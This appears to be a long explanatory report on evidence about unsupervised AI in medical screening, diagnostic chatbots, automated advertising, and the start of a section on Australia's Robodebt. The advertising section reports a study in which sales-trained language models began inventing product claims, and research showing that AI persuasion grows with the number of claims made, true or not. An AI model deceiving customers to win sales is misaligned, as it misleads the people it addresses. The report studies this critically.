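A specialist examining an eye may also notice other diseases. The system cleared six people with a sign of possible glaucoma, about two of whom probably had it, and 13 with signs that can point to macular degeneration. The trial was not designed to measure this, and the numbers are small. Still, a patient told that the test found nothing may think her eyes are healthy, when the software has ruled out only one disease. The researchers' affiliations also include IDx, which makes the system, though the independent reading centre made it harder for the company to influence the result.

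### Does screening lead to treatment?

A correct referral helps only if the patient attends the appointment. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes the ACCESS trial, which compared offering young people an AI examination during their diabetes appointment with giving them a referral and advice. The review *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports that everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22 per cent of those given a referral. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64 per cent then saw an eye-care provider.

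Much of this gain comes from having a camera in the room. A nurse could take the same photographs and send them to a specialist, but the patient would then have to wait for the result. A trial in Rwanda suggests that waiting makes patients less likely to attend their referral. The review reports that 51.5 per cent attended when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6 per cent when people graded the images later.

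*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, an analysis of six studies, includes an American programme in which AI assisted human graders. In that programme, 35.5 per cent of patients attended a follow-up with AI and 12 per cent without it. This is evidence for using AI in screening, but not for removing the graders.

These studies measured attendance and do not show how many people kept their sight because of the AI, which would take years to find out. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5 per cent of American diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023.

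*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, which answers one objection to unsupervised AI. The review calls this transfer of liability exceptional.

### X-rays and mammograms

Hospitals could use AI in a similar way for chest X-rays. The software would report the X-rays it judges normal and send the rest to a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues for this in Britain, where there are 30 per cent fewer radiologists than needed and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Under this proposal, the clinician who ordered the X-ray could still ask a radiologist to look at it.

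Radiologists read every film the software doesn't clear, so the designers can make it very cautious. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films are abnormal. At a cautious setting, the software might clear 360 of the 900 normal films and one abnormal one, leaving radiologists 361 fewer films to read. At a less cautious setting, it might clear 720 normal films and five abnormal ones. This saves about twice as much work but misses five times as many patients with abnormalities. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the five patients have, since missing a tumour is much worse than missing a healed rib fracture, and on how many a tired radiologist would have missed.

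The British article *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that between 1 and 20 per cent of chest x-rays in published studies are abnormal, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal ones. It also says several studies show that AI may distinguish normal from abnormal x-rays accurately. But a study in which radiologists also report the x-rays cannot show what happens to patients when the software wrongly clears them and no one else checks.

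The evidence for AI in mammography is much stronger, but it comes from a system in which a radiologist still read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. The AI therefore replaced only the second reader, and only for women with lower scores.

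Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors later diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

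The news site ecancer describes this as a 12 per cent reduction, but in a trial of this size that is roughly 82 cancers instead of 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer got a false alarm. These results are a good reason to let some mammograms have a single human reader, but they provide little evidence about mammograms read only by AI.

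### Chatbots that take a medical history

Software can get most of the information it needs from a photograph of an eye, but to assess a stomach ache, a language model has to choose what to ask and rely on the patient's description. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) does this in a text chat. It asks about symptoms, keeps a list of possible diagnoses and missing information, checks its summary with the patient, and then suggests what the problem might be.

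In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a conversational diagnostic AI, with 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it, for example if the advice might cause harm. The same physician then talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

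The physicians never had to stop a chat, but they stepped in three times. They asked further questions once to rule out an emergency, clarified once when the patient should seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE once for describing a past operation as upcoming.

Eight weeks later, reviewers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who kept their appointments to establish what had been wrong with them. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the right one, or something very close to it, for 90 per cent of these patients, but its first choice was right for only 56 per cent. Such a list is useful to a doctor who can examine the patient and order tests, but a system working alone would have to choose what to do next.

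Two large randomised trials in China came out in January 2026. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,069 hospital patients to use a chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for a specialist. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average for patients who had used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it at all. Help from staff made no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the chatbot could operate autonomously.

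In this trial, "autonomously" means that patients could use the chatbot on their own, but every patient then saw a specialist. The specialists rated the chatbot's reports far higher than the control group's, but the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex. The trial shows that the chatbot can save busy doctors time. Shorter consultations are not necessarily better, though, and the trial did not test whether patients recovered sooner.

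The other trial, reported in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to care without a doctor, since the chatbot, P&P Care, gave 2,113 people primary-care consultations. Both groups used the chatbot, but only one got short lessons on how to use it, so the trial tested the effect of the lessons. The group that got them showed more awareness of their health needs in the conversations. The researchers had no group with ordinary care because doctors were too scarce and did not want to record their consultations. They report that every response was safe and free of invented facts, but this is based on the text alone, as they did not follow patients to see whether the advice worked.

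### When the patient has to supply the facts

Models often do better on written cases than with real people. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and imagined having the problem at home. They then named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could ask one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

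The models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5 per cent of the time, significantly worse than the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts help to explain where the other 60 percentage points went. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations. Roughly speaking, out of 100 cases:

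- the model would have named a relevant condition in 95 if it had seen all the facts;
- it named one in about 69 when a person described the problem;
- the person put one in their final answer in fewer than 35.

The first drop happened largely because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. A doctor would ask about the rest, but someone without medical training doesn't know to mention a stiff neck along with a headache. The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

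The second drop happened after the model had given a useful answer. It suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and only a third of its suggestions were right. The participants' choices were hardly more accurate than if they had listed everything it mentioned.

The fair comparison for AMIE's 90 per cent is the middle figure, 69 per cent, because both measure what the system suggested rather than what patients would have done about it. AMIE still did better, perhaps because it uses a newer model and asks questions systematically. But its patients saw a clinician afterwards, so the study didn't show whether they could have acted sensibly on AMIE's list alone.

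Bean and colleagues' experiment also has weaknesses. The participants were not ill, and someone with a terrible headache may describe it better than someone reading about one. The models are now old, and later ones may ask better questions. But better medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem, since these models already did well on written cases. However, even with all the facts, they recommended the right course of action only 56.3 per cent of the time.

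The researchers also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients got better results than the real people, and the two groups' scores were only weakly related. This is a reason to be careful with studies that use simulated patients, including recent ones with impressive results. MIRA, an AI agent that works in electronic health records, diagnosed nearly 88 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 78 per cent for a panel of physicians, according to a summary on Science Media Centre Spain's *Catherine Pope* page. The Decoder points out that MIRA was tested on simulated cases, as was a version of AMIE that manages illness over several visits, described in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026).

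*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 150 simulated consultations in Polish. The models had to ask questions to get the facts, which is a harder and more realistic test than reading a finished case. The study still calls for trials in ordinary clinics to measure how its own system, Doctorina, affects patients. *AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, March 2026) concludes more bluntly that chatbots are not yet ready to replace doctors.

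### What the trials could not detect

Even a perfect record in 100 conversations is weak evidence about rare harm. If AMIE gave dangerous advice in 3 per cent of conversations, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of giving none in 100. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations without any dangerous advice. At that rate, a service with a million users a year could harm 1,000 people.

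The patients in trials also tend to be easier to treat than those a public service would get. The Boston study excluded people who were pregnant, needed emergency care or had a mental-health complaint. Participants had to speak English, have only one main problem and own a computer. More than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits were by people over 60, whereas about half of the participants were under 50. No participant turned out to need emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency.

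Two people who should have been excluded entered the study because the reason for seeking care in their record was not what they wanted to discuss. One talked about a pregnancy and the other about mental health. The researchers could remove them from the study and leave their care to the clinic, but an unsupervised service has to recognise such patients itself.

Software can also change after the test. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected little loss of quality, but 50 conversations with each version are too few to reveal a modest difference. The makers of IDx-DR locked their software before their trial began. When the company, now called Digital Diagnostics, adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, it ran a new study at eight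 primary-care sites, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Running a new study is slow, but without one, clinics would be relying on the results of a different product.

Short studies also miss late consequences. Eight weeks is enough to see whether pneumonia caused a cough, but perhaps not whether an early cancer did. For 52 of the 98 Boston patients, the diagnosis counted as correct was a clinician's judgement that no test had confirmed, so if the problem went away by itself, nobody could be sure what it had been.

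### Better than a doctor, or better than nothing?

An AI's error rate means little unless it is compared with that of clinicians, who also make mistakes. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 33 to 73 per cent of diabetic eye disease by looking into the eye, judged by a similar expert standard. The AI's 87.2 per cent looks much better, although the patients in those studies may have been harder to diagnose.

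Access to testing and follow-up care may matter more than the AI's accuracy. Suppose 238 of 1,000 people with diabetes have diabetic eye disease. If half of them see an ophthalmologist who detects 73 per cent of cases, about 87 get a diagnosis. If all of them have the AI test at a routine visit, it flags 208 of them. About 133 of those see a specialist if 64 per cent go, as in the ACCESS trial, but only 74 do if 35.5 per cent go, as in the American programme with human graders, even though the AI is equally accurate in both cases. A clinic that buys the software without arranging appointments for the people it flags might therefore help fewer patients than ordinary care would.

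In the Boston study, evaluators who did not know whether AMIE or a clinician had written each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', though the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. However, the clinicians had examined the patients and could consult their records, while AMIE had only the chat. The clinicians had also received AMIE's transcript, and had read it before the visit in about three-quarters of the cases for which they completed a survey. The study therefore compares AMIE alone with clinicians who often had its help, and does not show how either compares with an unassisted clinician.

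People who cannot see a doctor usually have some alternative to a chatbot. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group had no doctor either, but its members were better at identifying conditions than participants with a chatbot. A chatbot might help more in a village with poor internet access and no pharmacy, but the Chinese primary-care trial could not show this because it had no group without one.

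### Which tasks the evidence covers

The strongest evidence for using AI without a clinician is in screening adults with diabetes for one eye disease, with a specialist examining everyone the software flags. This task suits AI because the question is narrow, the software can reject a bad photograph, and a patient whose disease it misses can normally still be diagnosed at the next screening. Identifying normal chest X-rays has some of these advantages, but it needs trials in which the software's reports are final and researchers check what happened to the patients it cleared.

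The evidence on conversational AI covers collecting a patient's history before a clinician takes over. Even *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which ran in Google's health app until May 2026, tests whether a specially designed agent prepares people for an appointment better than a basic chatbot does. None of these studies let a language model decide alone that someone with a new pain could safely stay at home and then checked how that person fared. They also leave out emergencies, pregnancy, suicidal patients, and starting or changing a drug. A trial of the stay-at-home decision could begin with minor complaints, randomly assign patients to the AI or to ordinary care, and compare hospital admissions and missed diagnoses over the following months.

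## What automated marketing does without review

An advertising system can measure within hours which of two adverts sold more backpacks, while medical researchers may wait years to learn whether a screening programme saved anyone's sight. But the sales figures do not show whether the adverts were true, or who never had the chance to see them.

### From a budget to an advert

Suppose a shop has €3,000 to advertise backpacks this month and uses Advantage+, Meta's set of automated advertising tools. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, lists what the shop must provide: an objective, a budget, a country, and some text, pictures or videos. The system decides who sees which version, where and at what price. Google's Performance Max works similarly and runs one campaign across Google's search results, YouTube, Gmail and Maps, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *SEA im KI-Zeitalter* (2026).

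The work has five steps:

1. The system makes variants. From 10 headlines, 5 pictures and 4 descriptions, it can build 200 different adverts.
2. It picks an audience by predicting which people will respond to which version.
3. It bids for each advertising slot. If it estimates that someone who clicks has a 2 per cent chance of buying a €40 backpack, a click from that person brings in 80 cents of sales on average, and the system bids accordingly.
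4. It measures the results, usually through code on the shop's website that reports each sale.
5. It moves the money. If €600 spent on one advert brought 30 sales and €600 on another brought 10, more of the budget goes to the first, and the cycle starts again.

Before the campaign, the shop's staff choose the goal, exclude certain search terms and check the text and pictures. They can pause the campaign while it runs, and afterwards they can read a report of the searches that triggered their adverts. The choice of goal matters most. GoogleWatchBlog warns that a firm that counts simple page views as successes, or counts the same sale twice, trains the system to pursue the wrong thing.

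Approving every advert is much harder. Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) describes a client's job that needed 1,000 separate pieces of text and imagery, which would take about 33 hours to check at two minutes each. Checking each piece separately is also not enough. A person could read all 19 ingredients of the backpack campaign in a few minutes and find nothing wrong, but the headline "fully waterproof" may be true of the backpack in one picture and false of the backpack in another. If the system also rewrites the text to suit each search, there is no fixed list of adverts to approve.

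### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants advertisers to need only a credit card and a business goal. Marketing Brew cites a Wall Street Journal report that this could happen by the end of 2026, but the media buyers it interviewed in April expected it to take much longer. Some complained that Meta kept switching on new AI features without telling them. Meta replied that since March it had saved the preferences of advertisers who opted out of its automated creative tools.

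*Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reported that Meta had announced a suite in June that would need only "context and guidance" from the advertiser. In October, Meta presented AI agents that create and optimise campaigns, according to *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (Engage, 2026). Google began automatically moving older search campaigns to its AI Max system in September, on the timetable described in *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns* (Adegbola, 2026). AI Max can show an advert for searches the advertiser never listed, rewrite the advert and choose which page of the advertiser's website to open.

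Both companies could therefore automate nearly every step by late 2026, although advertisers still set the goals and kept some control. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Launches New Search and AI Max Experimentation Tools* describes how advertisers can test AI Max against a control group while keeping their brand and location limits. They can also undo changes that Google's planning tool has made.

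In El Cronista's *Google Ads cambia con la IA*, an agency owner who tested AI Max in dozens of accounts, some of them in healthcare, complains that it bought irrelevant clicks and wrote adverts promising things the firms did not offer. The owner recommends checking every week what Google has published in a firm's name. Agencies earn money from this kind of checking, so the column is not neutral. Still, a weekly check could find false promises, and the advertiser can verify that they are false.

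### What field experiments have found

The largest field experiment on AI-written adverts comes from Meta. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2025) compared two language models that suggest advertising text. One had learned to imitate good adverts, and the other had also learned from data on which past adverts people clicked. Over ten weeks, in a test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those using the second model got 6.7 per cent more clicks per view than those using the first. For example, if adverts written with the first model got 300 clicks per 10,000 views, those written with the second would get about 320.

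This gain is modest for one firm but large across Meta's platform, which earned $196 billion from advertising in 2025, according to Bizcommunity's *Warc* (2026). However, the experiment compared one AI model with another, and advertisers could edit or reject the suggestions, so it does not measure the benefit of removing human review.

Other experiments compared AI with human work. In *The Power of Generative Marketing* (2025), Hartmann, Exner and Domdey found that a banner advert with the best AI-generated image got 50 per cent more clicks per view than one with a professional stock photograph, in a test with about 173,000 views. A firm that used the first image it generated should expect a smaller gain. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral had people make adverts with either a human or an AI partner, then ran the adverts on social media. Adverts from both kinds of team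 performed about equally well.

Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. *Meta*, from advertising.gr, relays a claim that businesses using Meta's AI assistant cut their cost per result by 12 per cent. Without random assignment, nobody can tell whether the assistant caused the reduction or whether better-run businesses were more likely to follow its advice.

The experiments suggest that AI can cheaply make adverts that are at least as effective as those made by people. But the experiments mostly measured clicks, which a false claim can attract as well as a true one.

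### Training a model to sell

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether a language model that learns to sell also learns to mislead. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote two sales pitches. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different personalities, who each commented on the pitches and chose one.

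El and Zou trained the models in two ways: one taught them to write more like the pitches that most customers preferred, and the other also taught them to predict the customers' comments. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to check the pitches against the product descriptions for misleading claims. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

| Model and what it learned from | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
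|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one example, the untrained model advertised a case for a Garmin watch without mentioning what the case was made of. After training on winning pitches and comments, the model praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone.

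The study's abstract makes the effect sound larger than this. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,000 to 26. If each model wrote one pitch per product, a difference that small could easily be chance. Qwen's results do not fit the idea of a bargain very well, because it became more misleading but sold hardly any better.

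All four results were in the same direction, though, as were most of those from similar experiments with election messages and social media posts. El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people instead of simulated customers. Shown the pitches in pairs, people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

The customers in the simulation never received the product, so they could not return a watch case that turned out to be plastic or leave a bad review. A real shop could train its system to avoid false claims by counting the cost of returns against each advert. This would work for a watch case but not for a vitamin pill, because buyers can rarely tell whether the pill did anything.

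A small rise in the rate of misleading adverts can still matter because companies run so many. Three more in every 1,000 would mean 3,000 more in a million. A customer who sees one has no reason to compare it with the original product description, and no way to know that an earlier version left out the misleading claim.

### Persuasion by conversation

A chatbot can do more than an advert because it can answer a customer's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. In the last, which is the closest to selling, people chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

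The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap. But they had to persuade donors in writing, and the donors were giving away small sums they had just received.

The earlier experiments, on political opinions, suggest why the AI did so well. It wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. A system trained to persuade might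 therefore learn to make more claims, whether or not they are true.

After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, researchers found no lasting effect when people made a new decision about donating roughly four and a half months later. This is reassuring about politics but less so about sales, because a customer who signs a two-year contract still has to pay after the effect has faded.

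The customer is also unlikely to notice what happened. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims in each political conversation. A shopper who faced that many would have to look up each one to find the false ones, and she would remember the purchase as her own well-informed choice. Persuasion isn't harmful in itself, and Save the Children presumably put the money to good use. But persuasion becomes harmful when the product is bad for the buyer, and the size of the effect doesn't show whether it is.

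### Who gets to see a job advert

A job advert can reach mostly men even if the employer never asked for that. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts for real jobs and gave Facebook the same target audience for each. Facebook's system delivered the adverts for timber industry jobs to an audience that was about 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was about 85 per cent female.

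The researchers also made pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank square but software could still read the image. Delivery was skewed in nearly the same way as with visible pictures. Viewers could not have caused the skew by reacting to a picture they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have predicted from the image who was likely to be interested.

Prices can also skew who sees an advert. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. More men than women saw it, although women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click. Advertisers compete harder for women's attention, which makes it more expensive. If a view by a man costs 4 cents and a view by a woman costs 6, €240 buys 6,000 views by men or 4,000 by women, so a system that looks for cheap views will show the advert to men.

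*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether Facebook shows men and women different job adverts only because they want or qualify for different jobs. It compared adverts for jobs with similar requirements. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men, while Instacart's include more women. Facebook showed the Instacart advert to relatively more women. LinkedIn's delivery showed no such skew, which suggests that platforms can avoid it.

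Legal action changed Facebook's advertising system in two steps. In 2019, Facebook settled with civil-rights groups and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode. This did not address skewed delivery, which can occur without such targeting. In 2022, Meta settled a housing case with the US Department of Justice, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to change the delivery system itself. Its new system estimates how an advert's actual audience differs from the eligible audience by sex and ethnicity, and adjusts bids to narrow the gap. One target was to keep the difference by sex within 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of the housing adverts it covered.

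*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed Meta to meet its targets by showing an advert to fewer men instead of to more women. The researchers tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

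The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by gender when it showed job adverts to Dutch users. The Institute's findings are not binding.

Even a woman who knew about the job could not discover any of this from her own screen, because most people never see most adverts. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of viewers. The advertiser may not know either, which limits what a reviewer at the firm could do. The reviewer could approve a fair job advert and never learn that the platform had shown it almost entirely to men.

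### Scams that pass automated checks

Platforms also use software to decide which advertisers to trust. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. In one document, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher-risk" scam adverts a day, or roughly four for each of the approximately 3.5 billion people who use its apps daily.

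Meta's software did flag many of these advertisers as suspicious. But Information Age reports that the company's policy was to ban advertisers only if it was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud, and to charge other suspects higher rates. Suppose the software correctly estimates a 90 per cent chance of fraud for each of 1,000 advertisers. None would be banned, so about 900 fraudsters would keep advertising. Banning all 1,000 would also remove about 100 honest businesses, which is why a company might want a high threshold.

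Higher prices should deter some fraudsters, because their adverts win fewer auctions. However, Meta then earns more from each scam advert that does run, so it has a mixed incentive, whatever its intentions. It could hold a suspect's adverts until a person had checked the business, rather than choosing between banning the suspect and taking its money. If a check took 30 minutes, 1,000 suspects would take 500 hours. This is much more practical than having people approve every advert, because they would check only businesses the software had already flagged.

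Personalisation made the problem worse for some users. According to Information Age, people who clicked on a scam advert then saw more of them. The system could do this just by tracking clicks, without identifying which adverts were scams. As a result, the people most likely to fall for fraud were shown the most scam adverts.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10 per cent estimate was rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate adverts. He gave no corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Fewer reports could mean fewer scams, but people report only the scams they recognise. Because Reuters' figures are based on internal estimates and Meta's on its own records, an outside auditor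 with access to the advertising data could help settle the disagreement.

Unlike the woman who missed the job advert, victims of fraud often discover that they were cheated, but by then the seller has usually disappeared. They cannot see that the platform's software may have suspected the seller before they paid, and they may not know that there is anyone else to complain to.

### Medicines, loans and children

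The invented silicone in El and Zou's example would cost a customer the price of a watch case. The same kind of error can do much more damage when the product is riskier. A system might shorten "from 6 per cent a year for customers with excellent credit" to "6 per cent a year" because the short version gets more clicks. Someone who borrows €5,000 at 26 per cent would then owe about €1,000 more in interest than at the advertised rate for each year the full sum is outstanding. Lenders have to state the real rate in the contract, but a borrower in a hurry may trust the advert.

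Dropping a warning such as "not with blood-thinning medicines" from a health product's marketing could put someone in hospital. A system that learns from sales can't detect this harm, because sales data don't show whether a customer later bleeds. The people most likely to click may also be those most at risk, since people who search for a remedy are often ill. TheWrap's *Meta Rakes in Over $16 Billion on Fraudulent Ads* lists banned medical products and illegal gambling among the things advertised to Meta's users.

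Even an accurate advert can be unfair to children. Young children often don't recognise that an advert is meant to sell them something, and a sales pitch from a friendly, patient chatbot may be even harder for them to recognise. They also cannot judge what a purchase in a game costs if the price is in "gems", and a parent may not find out about it until the bill arrives.

Human approval is more practical in these areas than in marketing as a whole. A lender could write ten versions of its offer, have a compliance officer approve each complete advert, and let the system choose only among those ten. At 15 minutes each, the review would take two and a half hours. The lender would lose some clicks, but the system could no longer delete the conditions of the loan.

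### Rules on targeting

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from using profiling to target adverts at children, or at anyone if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnic origin. Platforms must also label adverts, name who paid for them and tell users the main reasons they are seeing them. The largest platforms must keep a public archive of the adverts they have shown. This helps with harms that no individual can see, because researchers can search the archive for false claims that ran for only a few hours. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including an inadequate archive.

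The DSA's targeting ban does not list sex as sensitive data, so a platform can use it in profiling for job adverts without breaking this rule. A woman whom the system excluded would have to rely on discrimination law, and she is unlikely to have the evidence she would need.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The Act would extend the DSA's two targeting bans from platforms to all traders, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). It would also ban "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as false claims that a product has nearly sold out. Children's games would have to switch off virtual currencies unless a parent agreed to them.

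The targeting rules are narrower than they appear. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the ban on profiling children applies only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, and that traders do not have to collect more data to find out. In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on targeting omits it. A gambler in debt would therefore still depend mainly on the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability, which applies only under demanding conditions.

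In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposed Digital Fairness Act but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. The rules on addictive design support her objection. Companies would have to let people turn off features such as autoplay (Kennedy van der Laan, *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), so someone who has trouble stopping would first have to find the setting.

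The proposal does bring people back into some automated sales. If a business offers an AI agent that can conclude contracts, customers could choose to approve every purchase or only certain ones, such as those above a maximum price. They would also have a right to reach human customer service if other means failed to solve a problem with a contract.

The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*. The plan is not yet law because the European Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so they could not take effect before late 2027 even if both approved them at once.

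### Rules on disclosure

Other laws require firms to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Since 2019, California has banned passing off bots as people to sell something. A New York law that took effect in June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires firms to make clear that their chatbots are AI, unless this is obvious, and to disclose deepfakes.

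Disclosing the use of AI respects people's wish to know whom they are talking to, but it may not make them harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy. Most people believed the labels naming AI as the author, yet the labelled messages changed their opinions about as much as the others. Shoppers may react differently from people reading about policy. Even so, a label identifies only who wrote the advert, whereas the borrower in the earlier example needed to know the interest rate.

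## What automated decisions by public authorities have done to rights

Someone on benefits can't safely ignore a government letter demanding $5,000 the way a shopper can ignore a misleading advert. Public authorities began automating such letters more than ten years ago, and inquiries, courts and ombudsmen have since examined several systems in detail. Some only followed fixed rules. The inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme called its automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Rule-based systems are still good evidence about unsupervised AI, because a demand that nobody approved does the same damage whether it comes from a simple formula or a neural network.

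### Australia's Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and some other benefits each fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared people's declared earnings with employers' figures held by the tax office to find those who had declared too little. If someone didn't explain a difference, or only confirmed the employer's total, the department used income averaging, which spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a full year.

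For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. She truthfully declares no income while on benefits. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the program averages to A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work.

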